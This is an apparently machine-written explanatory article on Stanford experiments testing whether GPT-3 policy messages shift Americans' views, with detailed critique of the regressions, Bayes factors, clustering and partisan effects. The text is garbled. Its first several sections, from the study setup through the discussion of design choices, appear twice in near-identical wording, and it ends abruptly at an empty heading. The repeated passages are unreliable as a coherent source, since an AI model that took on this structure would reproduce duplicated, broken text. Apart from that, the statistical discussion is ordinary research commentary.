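# Can GPT-3 persuade people on political issues? The experiments of Bai, Voelkel, Eichstaedt and Willer

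## How the experiments were set up

In late 2022, Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel, Johannes Eichstaedt and Robb Willer of Stanford University tested whether short texts written by GPT-3 could change Americans' views on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. They released the results as a preprint in February 2023 and published them in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, with Shane Muldowney added as an author. The texts moved readers' views by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments also tested messages written by members of the public, which moved readers about as much.

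The program was a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in reply to an instruction. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) describe related research that had not answered their question. Some researchers had tested whether people judge a text differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Others had asked readers how persuasive they found an LLM's messages, for instance in favour of vaccination. But people can admire an argument without changing their opinion, so the Stanford team measured participants' opinions before and after they read the text.

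### The models and the messages

Study 1 used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Bai and colleagues call GPT-3. Studies 2 and 3 used its successor, text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. These labels exaggerate the difference between the models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows OpenAI's documentation and puts both in the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by further training a code-writing model on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had given top marks. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the LLM learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

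For the smoking ban, the researchers typed "Please try your best to write a message of about 200 words" and asked that the message persuade a reader of the idea that "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." They ran this prompt until they had 50 messages. The later prompts asked for about 250 words and named a different policy. Nobody can now generate new messages with the same models, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* told developers to stop using them by 4 January 2024. The original messages are public.

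| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Total smoking ban in public places | Assault weapons ban | One of four: carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration |
| Model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| LLM messages | 50 | 50 | 15 for each policy |
| Conditions | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Control |
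| People who answered the advertisement | 2,096 | 3,541 | 1,795 |
| Participants in the analysis | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Average words, LLM messages | 189 | 285 | 281 to 287 |
| Average words, human messages | 158 | 242 | none |

Members of the public wrote the human messages. The team recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Fifty wrote about smoking and fifty about assault weapons, using the same prompt that the model received.

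The participants who read the messages were also recruited online. Study 1 was open to anyone who signed up, and Study 2 was balanced by party (780 Democrats and 760 Republicans). Study 3's sample matched the US population on gender, race and age but not on party, with 809 participants calling themselves Democrats and 333 Republicans.

### Measuring a change of mind

A participant first read a brief explanation of the policy and answered questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. Study 1 had five questions, and Bai and colleagues call the average of the answers policy support. On some questions a high number meant opposition, so the researchers reversed those answers before averaging. They chose a fine scale because they expected small shifts.

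The survey then randomly assigned each participant to a condition. Participants in the LLM condition read a message written by the model, and those in the Human condition read one written by a layperson. Those in the Human-in-the-Loop condition read an LLM message chosen by one of 300 other people, who had each picked the message they thought most likely to persuade from a set of five. Participants in the Control condition read a neutral text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

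To estimate the effect, the team fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one number from several others. For Studies 1 and 2 it was:

support after = *a* + *b*₁ × LLM + *b*₂ × Human + *b*₃ × Loop + *c* × support before + error

Each of the three condition variables equals 1 for participants in that condition and 0 for everyone else, so Control participants have 0 on all three. Each *b* is then the persuasive effect of one kind of message, the number of points by which it raises support compared with the unrelated text, among people who started at the same level. Study 3 had a single condition variable and added terms for the four policies.

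In an invented example, a reader gives five answers on smoking, 30, 45, 40, 35 and 50, which average 40. After she reads an LLM message, her answers average 46. The regression, fitted to everybody, gives *a* = 2, *c* = 0.97 and *b*₁ = 3. If she had read about skiing instead, the formula would predict 2 + 0.97 × 40 = 40.8. With an LLM message, it predicts 43.8. Of her 6-point rise, 0.8 would be predicted without any argument, and 3 is the estimated effect of LLM messages in general, which is the only part that counts as persuasion. The remaining 2.2 is error, which might come from a message that happened to suit her or from a careless click.

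The formula includes earlier support because random assignment still leaves small differences between groups. If the LLM group started 2 points higher, comparing only final scores would attribute most of those 2 points to the messages. As a check, the team also analysed the change from the earlier score to the later one, which is equivalent to fixing *c* at 1, as *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains. The results hardly changed. The team ran two further regressions without the Control condition to compare the kinds of message directly.

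Asking participants the same question before and after a message can affect their second answer. A participant who has just answered 40 may want to look consistent, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by randomly dropping the first question for some of 13,163 US adults. Three of their experiments compared separate groups, as the Stanford ones did, and each was run on three samples. All nine estimated effects were smaller when participants had been asked beforehand, by 10 to 56 percent, although only three of the nine differences were statistically significant. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs this drawback. This suggests that, if anything, the first question shrank the effects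 in the Stanford experiments a little, and it should have done so for human and LLM messages alike.

### Choices that could tilt the result

Many persuasion experiments test a single text per side, so an unusually strong or weak text can decide the outcome. Using fifty per source greatly reduces this risk. If messages from one source differ in strength with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single message could easily miss the source's average by 3 points, whereas the average of fifty typically misses it by about 0.4. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that in brain imaging, too, the number of items shown matters as much as the number of people who see them.

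According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), generalizing beyond the particular items in an experiment requires a model with random effects for them, which treats the items as a sample from many possible ones. The registered regression has no term for the individual message, so its margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow for predicting the effect of a new batch of messages. All fifty LLM messages on a policy also came from one prompt, and they may well resemble each other more than fifty people's essays do. Every message argued for its policy, and nobody tested whether opposing messages would have moved the same readers as far.

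To motivate the lay writers, the researchers promised $100 to the one whose message raised readers' support the most. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, object to comparisons with unmotivated participants, since a machine may look good only because the people it was compared with were not trying. The incentive was still small, because with fifty writers and one prize, an average writer could expect $2. The writers also had no chance to practise or see how readers had reacted. The human messages therefore represent what willing amateurs write in one sitting.

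The human writers were also amateurs who agreed with what they wrote. Only people whose own support for the policy was 60 or more could write a message or pick one for the Human-in-the-Loop condition. This rule keeps out half-hearted essays by opponents of a ban, and it resembles real campaigning, where people mostly argue for their own side. But it also means that the human messages don't represent what the average citizen would write. I expect the rule to matter more for the people who picked messages, since supporters may choose the argument they like over the one that would persuade a sceptic.

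## How the experiments were set up

In late 2022, Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel, Johannes Eichstaedt and Robb Willer of Stanford University tested whether short texts written by a language model could change Americans' views on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. They released the results as a preprint in February 2023 and published them in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, with Shane Muldowney as an added author. The texts moved readers by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments also used messages written by members of the public, which moved readers about as far.

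The program was a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to an instruction. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) describe related studies that had not answered their question. Some researchers had tested whether people judge a text differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Others had asked readers how persuasive they found an LLM's messages, for instance in favour of vaccination. But people can think an argument is good without changing their opinion, so the Stanford team measured participants' opinions before and after they read the text.

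### The models and the messages

Study 1 used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that Bai and colleagues call GPT-3. Studies 2 and 3 used its successor, text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. The two models are closer than these labels suggest. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows OpenAI's documentation and puts both in the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by further training a code-writing model on answers that people had written and on model answers that human raters had given top marks. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the LLM learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

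For the smoking ban, the researchers told GPT-3, "Please try your best to write a message of about 200 words", and asked that the message persuade a reader that "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." They collected 50 messages this way. In later prompts, they asked for about 250 words and named a different policy. The original messages are public, but no one can now generate new ones with the same models, because OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that developers had until 4 January 2024 to move off them.

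| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Total smoking ban in public places | Assault weapons ban | One of four: carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration |
| Model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| LLM messages | 50 | 50 | 15 for each policy |
| Conditions | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Human, Human-in-the-Loop, Control | LLM, Control |
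| People who answered the advertisement | 2,096 | 3,541 | 1,795 |
| Participants in the analysis | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Average words, LLM messages | 189 | 285 | 281 to 287 |
| Average words, human messages | 158 | 242 | none |

The human messages came from lay writers the team recruited on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They wrote fifty messages on smoking and fifty on assault weapons, using the same prompt that the model received.

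The readers were also recruited online. Study 1 used a convenience sample, Study 2 balanced the parties (780 Democrats and 760 Republicans), and Study 3 matched the US population on gender, race and age, but not party. In Study 3, 809 participants called themselves Democrats and 333 called themselves Republicans.

### Measuring a change of mind

Each participant first read a brief explanation of the policy and answered questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. Study 1 used five questions, and Bai and colleagues call the average of the answers policy support. On some questions a high number meant opposition, so the researchers reversed those scores before averaging. They chose such a fine scale because they expected small shifts.

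The survey then randomly assigned each participant to a condition. Participants in the LLM condition read one of the model's messages, and those in the Human condition read one by a lay writer. Those in the Human-in-the-Loop condition read an LLM message picked by one of 300 other people, who had each chosen the one they thought most likely to persuade out of five. Those in the Control condition read a neutral text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

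To estimate the effect, the team fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one number from several others. For Studies 1 and 2 it was:

support after = *a* + *b*₁ × LLM + *b*₂ × Human + *b*₃ × Loop + *c* × support before + error

Each of the three condition variables equals 1 for participants in that condition and 0 for everyone else, so all three are 0 for Control participants. Each *b* is therefore the persuasive effect of one kind of message, measured as how many more points of support it produces than the unrelated text does among people who started at the same level. Study 3 had a single condition variable and added terms for the four policies.

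Suppose a reader's five answers on smoking are 30, 45, 40, 35 and 50, which average 40, and after she reads an LLM message they average 46. Suppose also that the regression, fitted to all participants, gives *a* = 2, *c* = 0.97 and *b*₁ = 3. If she had read about skiing, the formula would predict 2 + 0.97 × 40 = 40.8. With an LLM message it predicts 43.8. Of her 6-point rise, 0.8 is predicted even without an argument. Another 3 points are the estimated effect of LLM messages in general, and only these count as persuasion. The remaining 2.2 are error, which might come from a message that happened to suit her or from a careless click.

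The formula includes earlier support because random assignment still leaves small differences between groups. If the LLM group started 2 points higher, comparing only final scores would attribute most of those 2 points to the messages. As a check, the team also analysed the difference between the later and earlier scores, and the results hardly changed. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains that using this difference amounts to fixing *c* at 1. The team also ran two regressions without the Control condition to compare the kinds of message directly.

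Asking participants for their opinion before the message can affect the answer they give afterwards. A participant who has just answered 40 may want to look consistent, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this on 13,163 US adults by leaving out the first question at random. Three of their experiments compared separate groups, as the Stanford ones did, and each ran on three samples. All nine estimated effects were smaller when the question had been asked beforehand, by 10 to 56 percent, although only three of the nine differences were statistically significant. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the loss. This suggests that if the first question affected the Stanford results at all, it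 made the effects a little smaller, presumably for human and LLM messages alike.

### Choices that could tilt the result

If an experiment uses only one text per side, one unusually strong or weak text can decide the result. Using fifty per source greatly reduces this risk. Suppose that messages from one source differ in strength with a standard deviation of 3 points. One message could easily miss the source's average by 3 points, whereas the average of fifty typically misses it by about 0.4. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging, where the number of items shown matters as much as the number of people who see them.

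Some of the problem remains, though. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), generalizing beyond the particular items in an experiment requires a model with random effects for them, which treats the items as a sample from many possible ones. The main regression has no term for the individual message, so its margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow for predicting the effect of a new batch of messages. All fifty LLM messages on a policy also came from one prompt, so they may well resemble each other more than fifty people's essays do. Every message argued for its policy, so the experiments don't show whether opposing messages would have moved the same readers as far.

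To motivate the lay writers, the researchers promised $100 to the one whose message proved most persuasive. Without such a reward, a model may seem persuasive only because the people it was compared with made little effort, an objection that Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) raise against comparisons with unmotivated participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The incentive was still small, because fifty messages competed for the one prize, an average of $2 per message.

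Only people whose own support for the policy was 60 or more could write a message or pick one for the Human-in-the-Loop condition. This rule kept out half-hearted messages from opponents, and it resembles real campaigning, where people mostly argue for their own side. But it also means the human benchmark does not quite represent the average citizen. The rule may have done more harm when people picked messages than when they wrote them, because a supporter can easily choose an argument that appeals to supporters over one that would persuade a sceptic.

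Studies 1 and 2 excluded anyone whose support was already above 95. Someone at 97 can rise by at most 3 points, so including such people adds noise and hides an effect that exists among others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already agreed, and they suggest that this was partly because those people had less room to move. Studies 1 and 2 applied their cut-off before random assignment, so it could not make the groups unequal, but the average effect describes only people at 95 or below. If a fifth of the public were above 95 and could not move, an effect of 3 points among the rest would be 2.4 points for the public as a whole. In the main text, Bai and colleagues give only a total that combines these exclusions with failed attention checks and dropouts.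 Study 3 had no cut-off, and it lost about 10 percent of those who responded, compared with 43 percent in each of the other two.

The researchers excluded a few participants after assignment, for missing final answers or repeated IDs. This could in principle unbalance the groups, for example if a dull message led people to quit.

The team preregistered all three studies, publicly filing its questions and planned analyses in advance (on 14 November, 5 December and 24 December 2022). It reports no departures from the plan. Preregistration stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works. The team also set its target sample sizes in advance at 1,200, 2,000 and 1,600, large enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting true effects of about 2.9, 1.9 and 1.2 points. It made no prediction about whether humans or LLMs would do better. The preregistration covers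 the regressions on policy support. Much of the other analysis, including the comparison of Democrats with Republicans, was exploratory, so those results are more tentative.

The researchers did not tell readers who had written their message, so prejudice for or against machines could not affect the results. Willer says in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) that the "only thing that varied was the content of the essays". Outside an experiment, a text may carry a label, and the design did not test what effect that would have. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, including Willer, adapted the design to test this. They showed 1,601 Americans LLM messages that they credited to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. The AI label produced 1.0 point less change than the human one,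 which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). They had picked policies on which few people hold firm views, so the result is a weaker guide to how labels would affect messages about gun control.

The comparison has a flaw, because what Willer calls "content" includes length, and the LLM messages were about a fifth longer than the human ones in both studies. This happened even though the instructions gave both the same target length and set a minimum for the humans (125 words in Study 1, 200 in Study 2). If longer messages persuade better because they hold more arguments, then part of the LLM's effect came from length, and the lay writers might have been more persuasive at equal length. The main regression does not adjust for length.

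There is some evidence that the amount of text matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its entire 4.1-point lead over coached elite debaters when they limited it to human message length and typing speed. But that study tested live conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as much per reply as the debaters, and the limits covered speed as well as length. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a one-fifth gap in length in a single essay. One can also defend the Stanford comparison as it stands, because a campaign that gives both sources the same instruction gets the longer text from the machine, and voters would read that text.

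### From preprint to journal

*Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*, the 2023 preprint by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, had four authors and 4,836 participants. The 2025 article has five authors and 4,829 participants, and its claims are more careful. Its title attributes the persuasion to LLM-generated messages rather than to artificial intelligence. The abstract changed from calling LLM messages "as persuasive as" those of lay humans to calling them "similarly effective". The preprint ended with a call for immediate attention to regulating misuse. In the article, Bai and colleagues still call for urgency from policymakers, but add that they find it hard to recommend any particular policy with confidence.

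Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI used the boldest wording when it announced the preprint. Its *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) describes the AI messages as "at least as persuasive as human-generated messages across all topics", but the team had tested human messages on only two of the six topics, smoking and assault weapons.

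## How far the messages moved readers, and how they compared with human ones

In all three studies, people who read an LLM message ended up more in favour of the policy than people who read the neutral text. The table shows Bai and colleagues' estimates of the persuasive effects, in points on the scale from 0 to 100. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which are calculated by a method that gives a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

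| Kind of message | Smoking ban (Study 1) | Assault weapons ban (Study 2) | Four policies together (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
| Human | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | not tested |
| Human-in-the-Loop | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | not tested |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of these effects, but they are small. An average of 3 points could mean that every reader moved by 3, or that one in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move.

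The LLM messages about assault weapons had half as much effect as those about smoking, although a newer model wrote them. The human messages also had less effect on assault weapons, and the two studies differed in their participants and message lengths as well as in the policy, so the results don't show that the newer model is less persuasive. Americans probably hold firmer views about guns than about smoking in public places.

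Study 3's figure is an average over four policies, each with about 400 participants. An estimate for a single policy would have a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. The article's supplement gives the results for each policy. Stanford HAI's 2023 announcement lists five of the six policies as ones on which LLM messages made participants "significantly more supportive", omitting only automatic voter registration.

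Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also rated how smart, compassionate and ethical the policy was. LLM messages raised these ratings by 2.91, 4.70 and 3.11 points compared with the neutral text, and human messages raised them by 2.80, 4.59 and 3.15.

Some of this movement might not be persuasion, because readers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. Bai and colleagues cite research that found little sign of this behaviour in online survey experiments. If it did happen, it presumably raised the measured effects of the LLM and human messages by similar amounts. The difference between the two effects would then be accurate, but both effects would be overestimated, so the difference would look smaller relative to them than it really is.

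### Whether human selection helped

On smoking, the LLM messages that people had picked from sets of five did 1.45 points better than unpicked ones (-0.43 to 3.34), and on assault weapons they did 0.52 points better (-0.70 to 1.74). Bai and colleagues pooled the two studies and found a gain of 0.94 points (-0.01 to 1.88, p = 0.052). If selection made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up in about 5.2% of experiments, just above the usual 5% threshold.

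The pooled figure depends somewhat on how the two studies are combined. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the team appears to have run one regression on the readers of both studies. Weighting each study's result by its precision instead gives a gain of about 0.8 points (-0.2 to 1.8). Bai and colleagues do not report this estimate, which is calculated from their published figures. Selection may well have helped a little, but the evidence is weak.

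How much picking one message out of five could have helped depends on how much the messages differed in strength. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* and estimated a standard deviation of 3.42 points between messages. Their messages also had larger effects, 5.77 points for a model of average size, so the Stanford messages may have differed less. If the standard deviation of the Stanford messages was 2 points, someone who always picked the most persuasive of five would have gained about 2.3 points, and the actual pickers achieved about two-fifths of that. This fits research that Bai and colleagues cite, in which laypeople were poor at predicting which political appeals would persuade.

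Picked LLM messages did not significantly outperform human-written ones either. The difference was 1.68 points on smoking (-0.26 to 3.62) and 0.01 on assault weapons (-1.20 to 1.23).

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "equal"

In the Stanford HAI article, Bai said that the AI's appeals "were as effective as ones written by humans" on several political issues. The experiments can't support so strong a claim, even for the two policies that had human messages. On smoking, LLM messages did 0.26 points better than human ones (-1.60 to 2.12), and on assault weapons they did 0.52 points worse (-1.74 to 0.70). Neither difference is significant, but Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often wrongly take a nonsignificant result to mean that there is no effect. Such a result may just as well mean that the study was too small to detect one.

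The intervals for the difference between the LLM and human effects are wide relative to the effects themselves, a comparison Bai and colleagues do not make. The human effect on smoking was 3.36 points. If the true difference were at the bottom of its interval, the LLM effect would be 3.36 - 1.60 = 1.76 points, about half the human one. At the top, it would be 5.48 points, or 1.6 times the human one. For assault weapons, the same calculation gives a range from a quarter of the human effect to 1.3 times it. These ratios are rough because they treat the human effect as exactly known.

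Combining the studies narrows the range. Weighting each difference by the inverse of its variance, so that the more precise study counts for more, gives a pooled difference of about -0.29 points (-1.3 to 0.7). The pooled human effect is about 2.7 points, so LLM messages could be from half as effective as human ones to 1.3 times as effective. This comparison, too, is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the article.

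If LLM messages were only half as persuasive as human ones, each study would still have found no significant difference slightly more than half the time, judging by the standard errors. The target sample sizes were large enough to detect a message's effect against the neutral text, but the difference between two effective messages is likely to be smaller and so harder to detect.

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. Researchers can instead run an equivalence test, in which they decide how large a difference would matter, called the margin, and test whether they can rule out anything larger. Bai and colleagues set no margin in the main text. On the pooled figures, the GPT-3 and human messages would pass as equivalent with a margin of 1.5 points but fail with a margin of 1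 point. Because 1.5 points is more than half the human effect, passing that test would be only weak evidence that the messages were about equally persuasive. A margin chosen after seeing the results also carries less weight.

Other experiments support rough parity between LLMs and humans on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the two Stanford comparisons with ten others, covering 17,422 participants in seven studies. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of LLMs (-0.048 to 0.093). That estimate is much more precise, but the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. The studies also ranged from vaccination messages to live debates, so their average is weak evidence about whether a language model and a layperson are equally persuasive on gun policy.

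### What the Bayes factors add

Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which seem to provide the missing evidence for equality. The Bayes factor BF01 measures how many times better the data fit "no difference" than "some difference". It was 24.57 for smoking and 22.74 for assault weapons. After the smoking result, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would put the probability of no difference at 96%. Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, cites a scale on which values from 20 to 150 are strong evidence.

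The catch is in "some difference". To calculate how well the data fit it, one must first assume how large the difference might be, and this assumption is called a prior. Bai and colleagues do not state their prior or their formula in the main text, but several of their values closely match an approximation that Faulkenberry describes. For large samples it comes to:

BF01 ≈ √*n* × exp(-*t*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of readers and *t* is the difference divided by its standard error. For smoking, Hölbling and colleagues count 600 readers in the two conditions, and *t* was 0.27. The square root of 600 is 24.5 and the exponential term is 0.96, so the formula gives 23.6, close to the reported 24.57. For assault weapons, with 1,008 readers and a *t* of -0.84, it gives 22.3, compared with 22.74 in the article.

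This approximation assumes a very wide prior. In the smoking study, it treats a gap of about 23 points between LLM and human messages as unremarkable, though nobody would expect such a gap when each kind of message moves readers by about 3 points. The data strongly favor "no difference" over a hypothesis that predicts such large gaps, even if they would give it little support over one that predicts small gaps.

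A narrower prior shows how much this matters. If the plausible differences follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation *τ*, and the estimate has standard error *s*, then:

BF01 = √(1 + *τ*²/*s*²) × exp(-(*t*²/2) × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²))

When *τ* is 1.5 points, about half the size of the effects, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.8 for smoking and 1.9 for assault weapons. On the scale that Faulkenberry cites, anything from 1 to 3 is weak evidence. The data are therefore strong evidence against a huge gap between LLM and human messages, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

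Two other Bayes factors in the article are puzzling because they far exceed the approximation's upper limit. The exponential term can never exceed 1, so the approximation can never exceed √*n*. For the ratings of the policies as smart, compassionate and ethical, *n* was about 2,400, so the limit is about 49. The value for "smart" is 48.44, as the formula predicts. The values for "compassionate" and "ethical" are far above 10,000, even though LLM and human messages were just as close together on those ratings. Bai and colleagues do not explain these two figures, which are best set aside.

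### Several readers for each message

The main regression has no term for the individual message, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. It seems to count every reader as an independent piece of evidence, since its reported degrees of freedom in Study 1 are 1,198, which is the 1,203 participants minus the five numbers the regression estimates.

If one message happens to be unusually good, all its readers move further together, and each additional reader of that message adds less new information. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for students who share a class:

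design effect = 1 + (*m* - 1) × ICC

In the Stanford studies, *m* is the number of readers per message, about 6 in Study 1 and 10 in Study 2. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the remaining variation between readers that comes from which message they read. Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect.

Bai and colleagues do not report an intraclass correlation (ICC) in the main text, so any value is an assumption. The standard errors imply that readers' final scores varied around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the messages' effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC would be 2²/10² = 0.04. With the 3.42 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, it would be about 0.12.

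| Assumed ICC | Intervals in Study 1 (6 readers per message) | Intervals in Study 2 (10 readers per message) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% wider | 20% wider |
| 0.12 | 26% wider | 44% wider |

The main finding holds even under the larger correction. The weakest LLM effect, 1.81 points on assault weapons, would have an interval of about 0.2 to 3.4, which still excludes zero. The correction does more to weaken the evidence that LLM and human messages are equally persuasive. With an ICC of 0.05, the interval for the pooled difference between them widens from (-1.3, 0.7) to (-1.5, 0.9).

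### Who moved furthest

In exploratory analyses of Studies 1 and 2 together, Bai and colleagues found that LLM messages persuaded Democrats more than Republicans. With party identity coded from 0 for a strong Democrat to 1 for a strong Republican, the estimated interaction was -5.16 points (-8.16 to -2.16), so the effect was about 5 points smaller on a strong Republican than on a strong Democrat. Since the average effect was about 2.5 points, strong Democrats moved by roughly 5 points and strong Republicans hardly at all.

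Human messages showed a similar pattern, with an interaction of -3.93 (-6.95 to -0.90). For the Human-in-the-Loop messages, the interaction was -2.42 and not significant (-5.48 to 0.65). The three intervals overlap substantially, so these results don't show that party matters more for one kind of message than for another.

LLM messages also had more effect on people who already supported the policy. Each additional point of earlier support was associated with 0.05 points more persuasion (0.02 to 0.08), so the effect would be 3 points larger for a reader who started at 80 than for one who started at 20. That difference is as large as the average effect, and the pattern appeared even though supporters had less room to move up the scale. In Stanford University's account of the research, Willer takes this as a sign that AI messages could increase polarization, because they strengthen views people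 already hold.

This second finding deserves some suspicion. The interaction with earlier support was 0.00 for human messages and only 0.01 for the Human-in-the-Loop messages, which the same model had written. If LLM texts appealed especially to people who already agreed, the Human-in-the-Loop messages would probably have shown a larger interaction too. Unless the pickers happened to remove whatever appealed to supporters, chance is a likely explanation for at least part of the difference.

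### Messages in one direction only

The party result is hard to interpret because none of the messages argued for a conservative position. Democrats may be easier to persuade in general, or people of either party may respond more to arguments that suit their side. The team could have told these explanations apart if half the messages had argued against an assault weapons ban.

Later experiments included conservative positions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the preprint of their 720-message study, list ten positions, including tighter restrictions at the US border and a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The effects varied widely by topic, even among conservative positions. Messages for privatizing more of veterans' healthcare moved readers much further than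 messages against affirmative action.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two directions more directly, using conversations with newer chatbots instead of single messages. In their second experiment, 6,157 people gave their views on a $15 minimum wage or on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the chatbots argued against whatever view the person held. The chatbots persuaded people in both directions, but were about twice as effective when arguing for the Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, raised the share of people on its side by 26 percentage points when it argued for the policies and by 12 when it argued against them.

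The people with the conservative view moved further here, which does not necessarily contradict the Stanford result. Every participant in this experiment heard arguments against their own side, whereas many of the Democrats in the Stanford studies read arguments for theirs. Chen and colleagues also caution that a different group of people heard each side, so the gap may come from the chatbots, the participants or the two issues.

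## How readers saw the authors of the messages

Few readers thought an AI program had written their message. In Study 2, Bai and colleagues asked participants who had most likely written it. The possible answers included an adult, a group of people, an expert on the topic, an intelligent adolescent and an artificial intelligence program. The AI program was the choice of 5.6% of people who had read an LLM message and 5.3% of people who had read a human message, so readers could not tell the two kinds of text apart.

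That was in December 2022, when few people had much experience with machine-written essays. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues asked Americans about an unlabelled message by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Only 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Some of the change may come from the answer options, since "unsure" was not listed in 2022. But readers today are probably quicker to suspect a machine than the Stanford participants were.

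### The ratings

Readers thought people had written the LLM messages, but they pictured a different kind of author than they did for the human-written messages. They rated the author on scales from 0 to 100. Bai and colleagues compared the ratings in the LLM and Human conditions on twelve traits, and six differed at the usual 5% threshold.

| Trait of the author | LLM minus human | 95% confidence interval | Data from |
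|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | +3.62 | 1.34 to 5.90 | Studies 1 and 2 |
| Logical | +3.47 | 1.33 to 5.61 | Studies 1 and 2 |
| Smart | +2.21 | 0.08 to 4.34 | Studies 1 and 2 |
| Angry | -7.25 | -9.95 to -4.55 | Studies 1 and 2 |
| Unique | -3.91 | -6.75 to -1.07 | Study 2 |
| Given to story-telling | -9.44 | -12.46 to -6.42 | Study 2 |

Ratings of the remaining traits (assertive, moral, warm, authentic, creative and interesting) did not differ significantly. The difference for "authentic" probably came close to significance. Its Bayes factor was only 6.29, compared with 19 to 40 for the other five. A Bayes factor of 6.29 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 under the large-sample approximation that fits most of the article's Bayes factors.

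If readers saw no difference on any of the twelve traits, and the tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant by chance 46% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. After the correction, the difference on "smart" was no longer significant (p = 0.504) and the difference on "unique" was marginal (p = 0.084).

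Both figures are exactly twelve times the uncorrected ones, as under the simpler and stricter Bonferroni rule. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve, the next by eleven, and so on. "Unique" has the fifth smallest, so its corrected value would be about 0.056, still just above the threshold. The abstract nevertheless links the persuasiveness of human messages to readers' sense that the author was unique, and does not mention the correction.

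### What the word counts add

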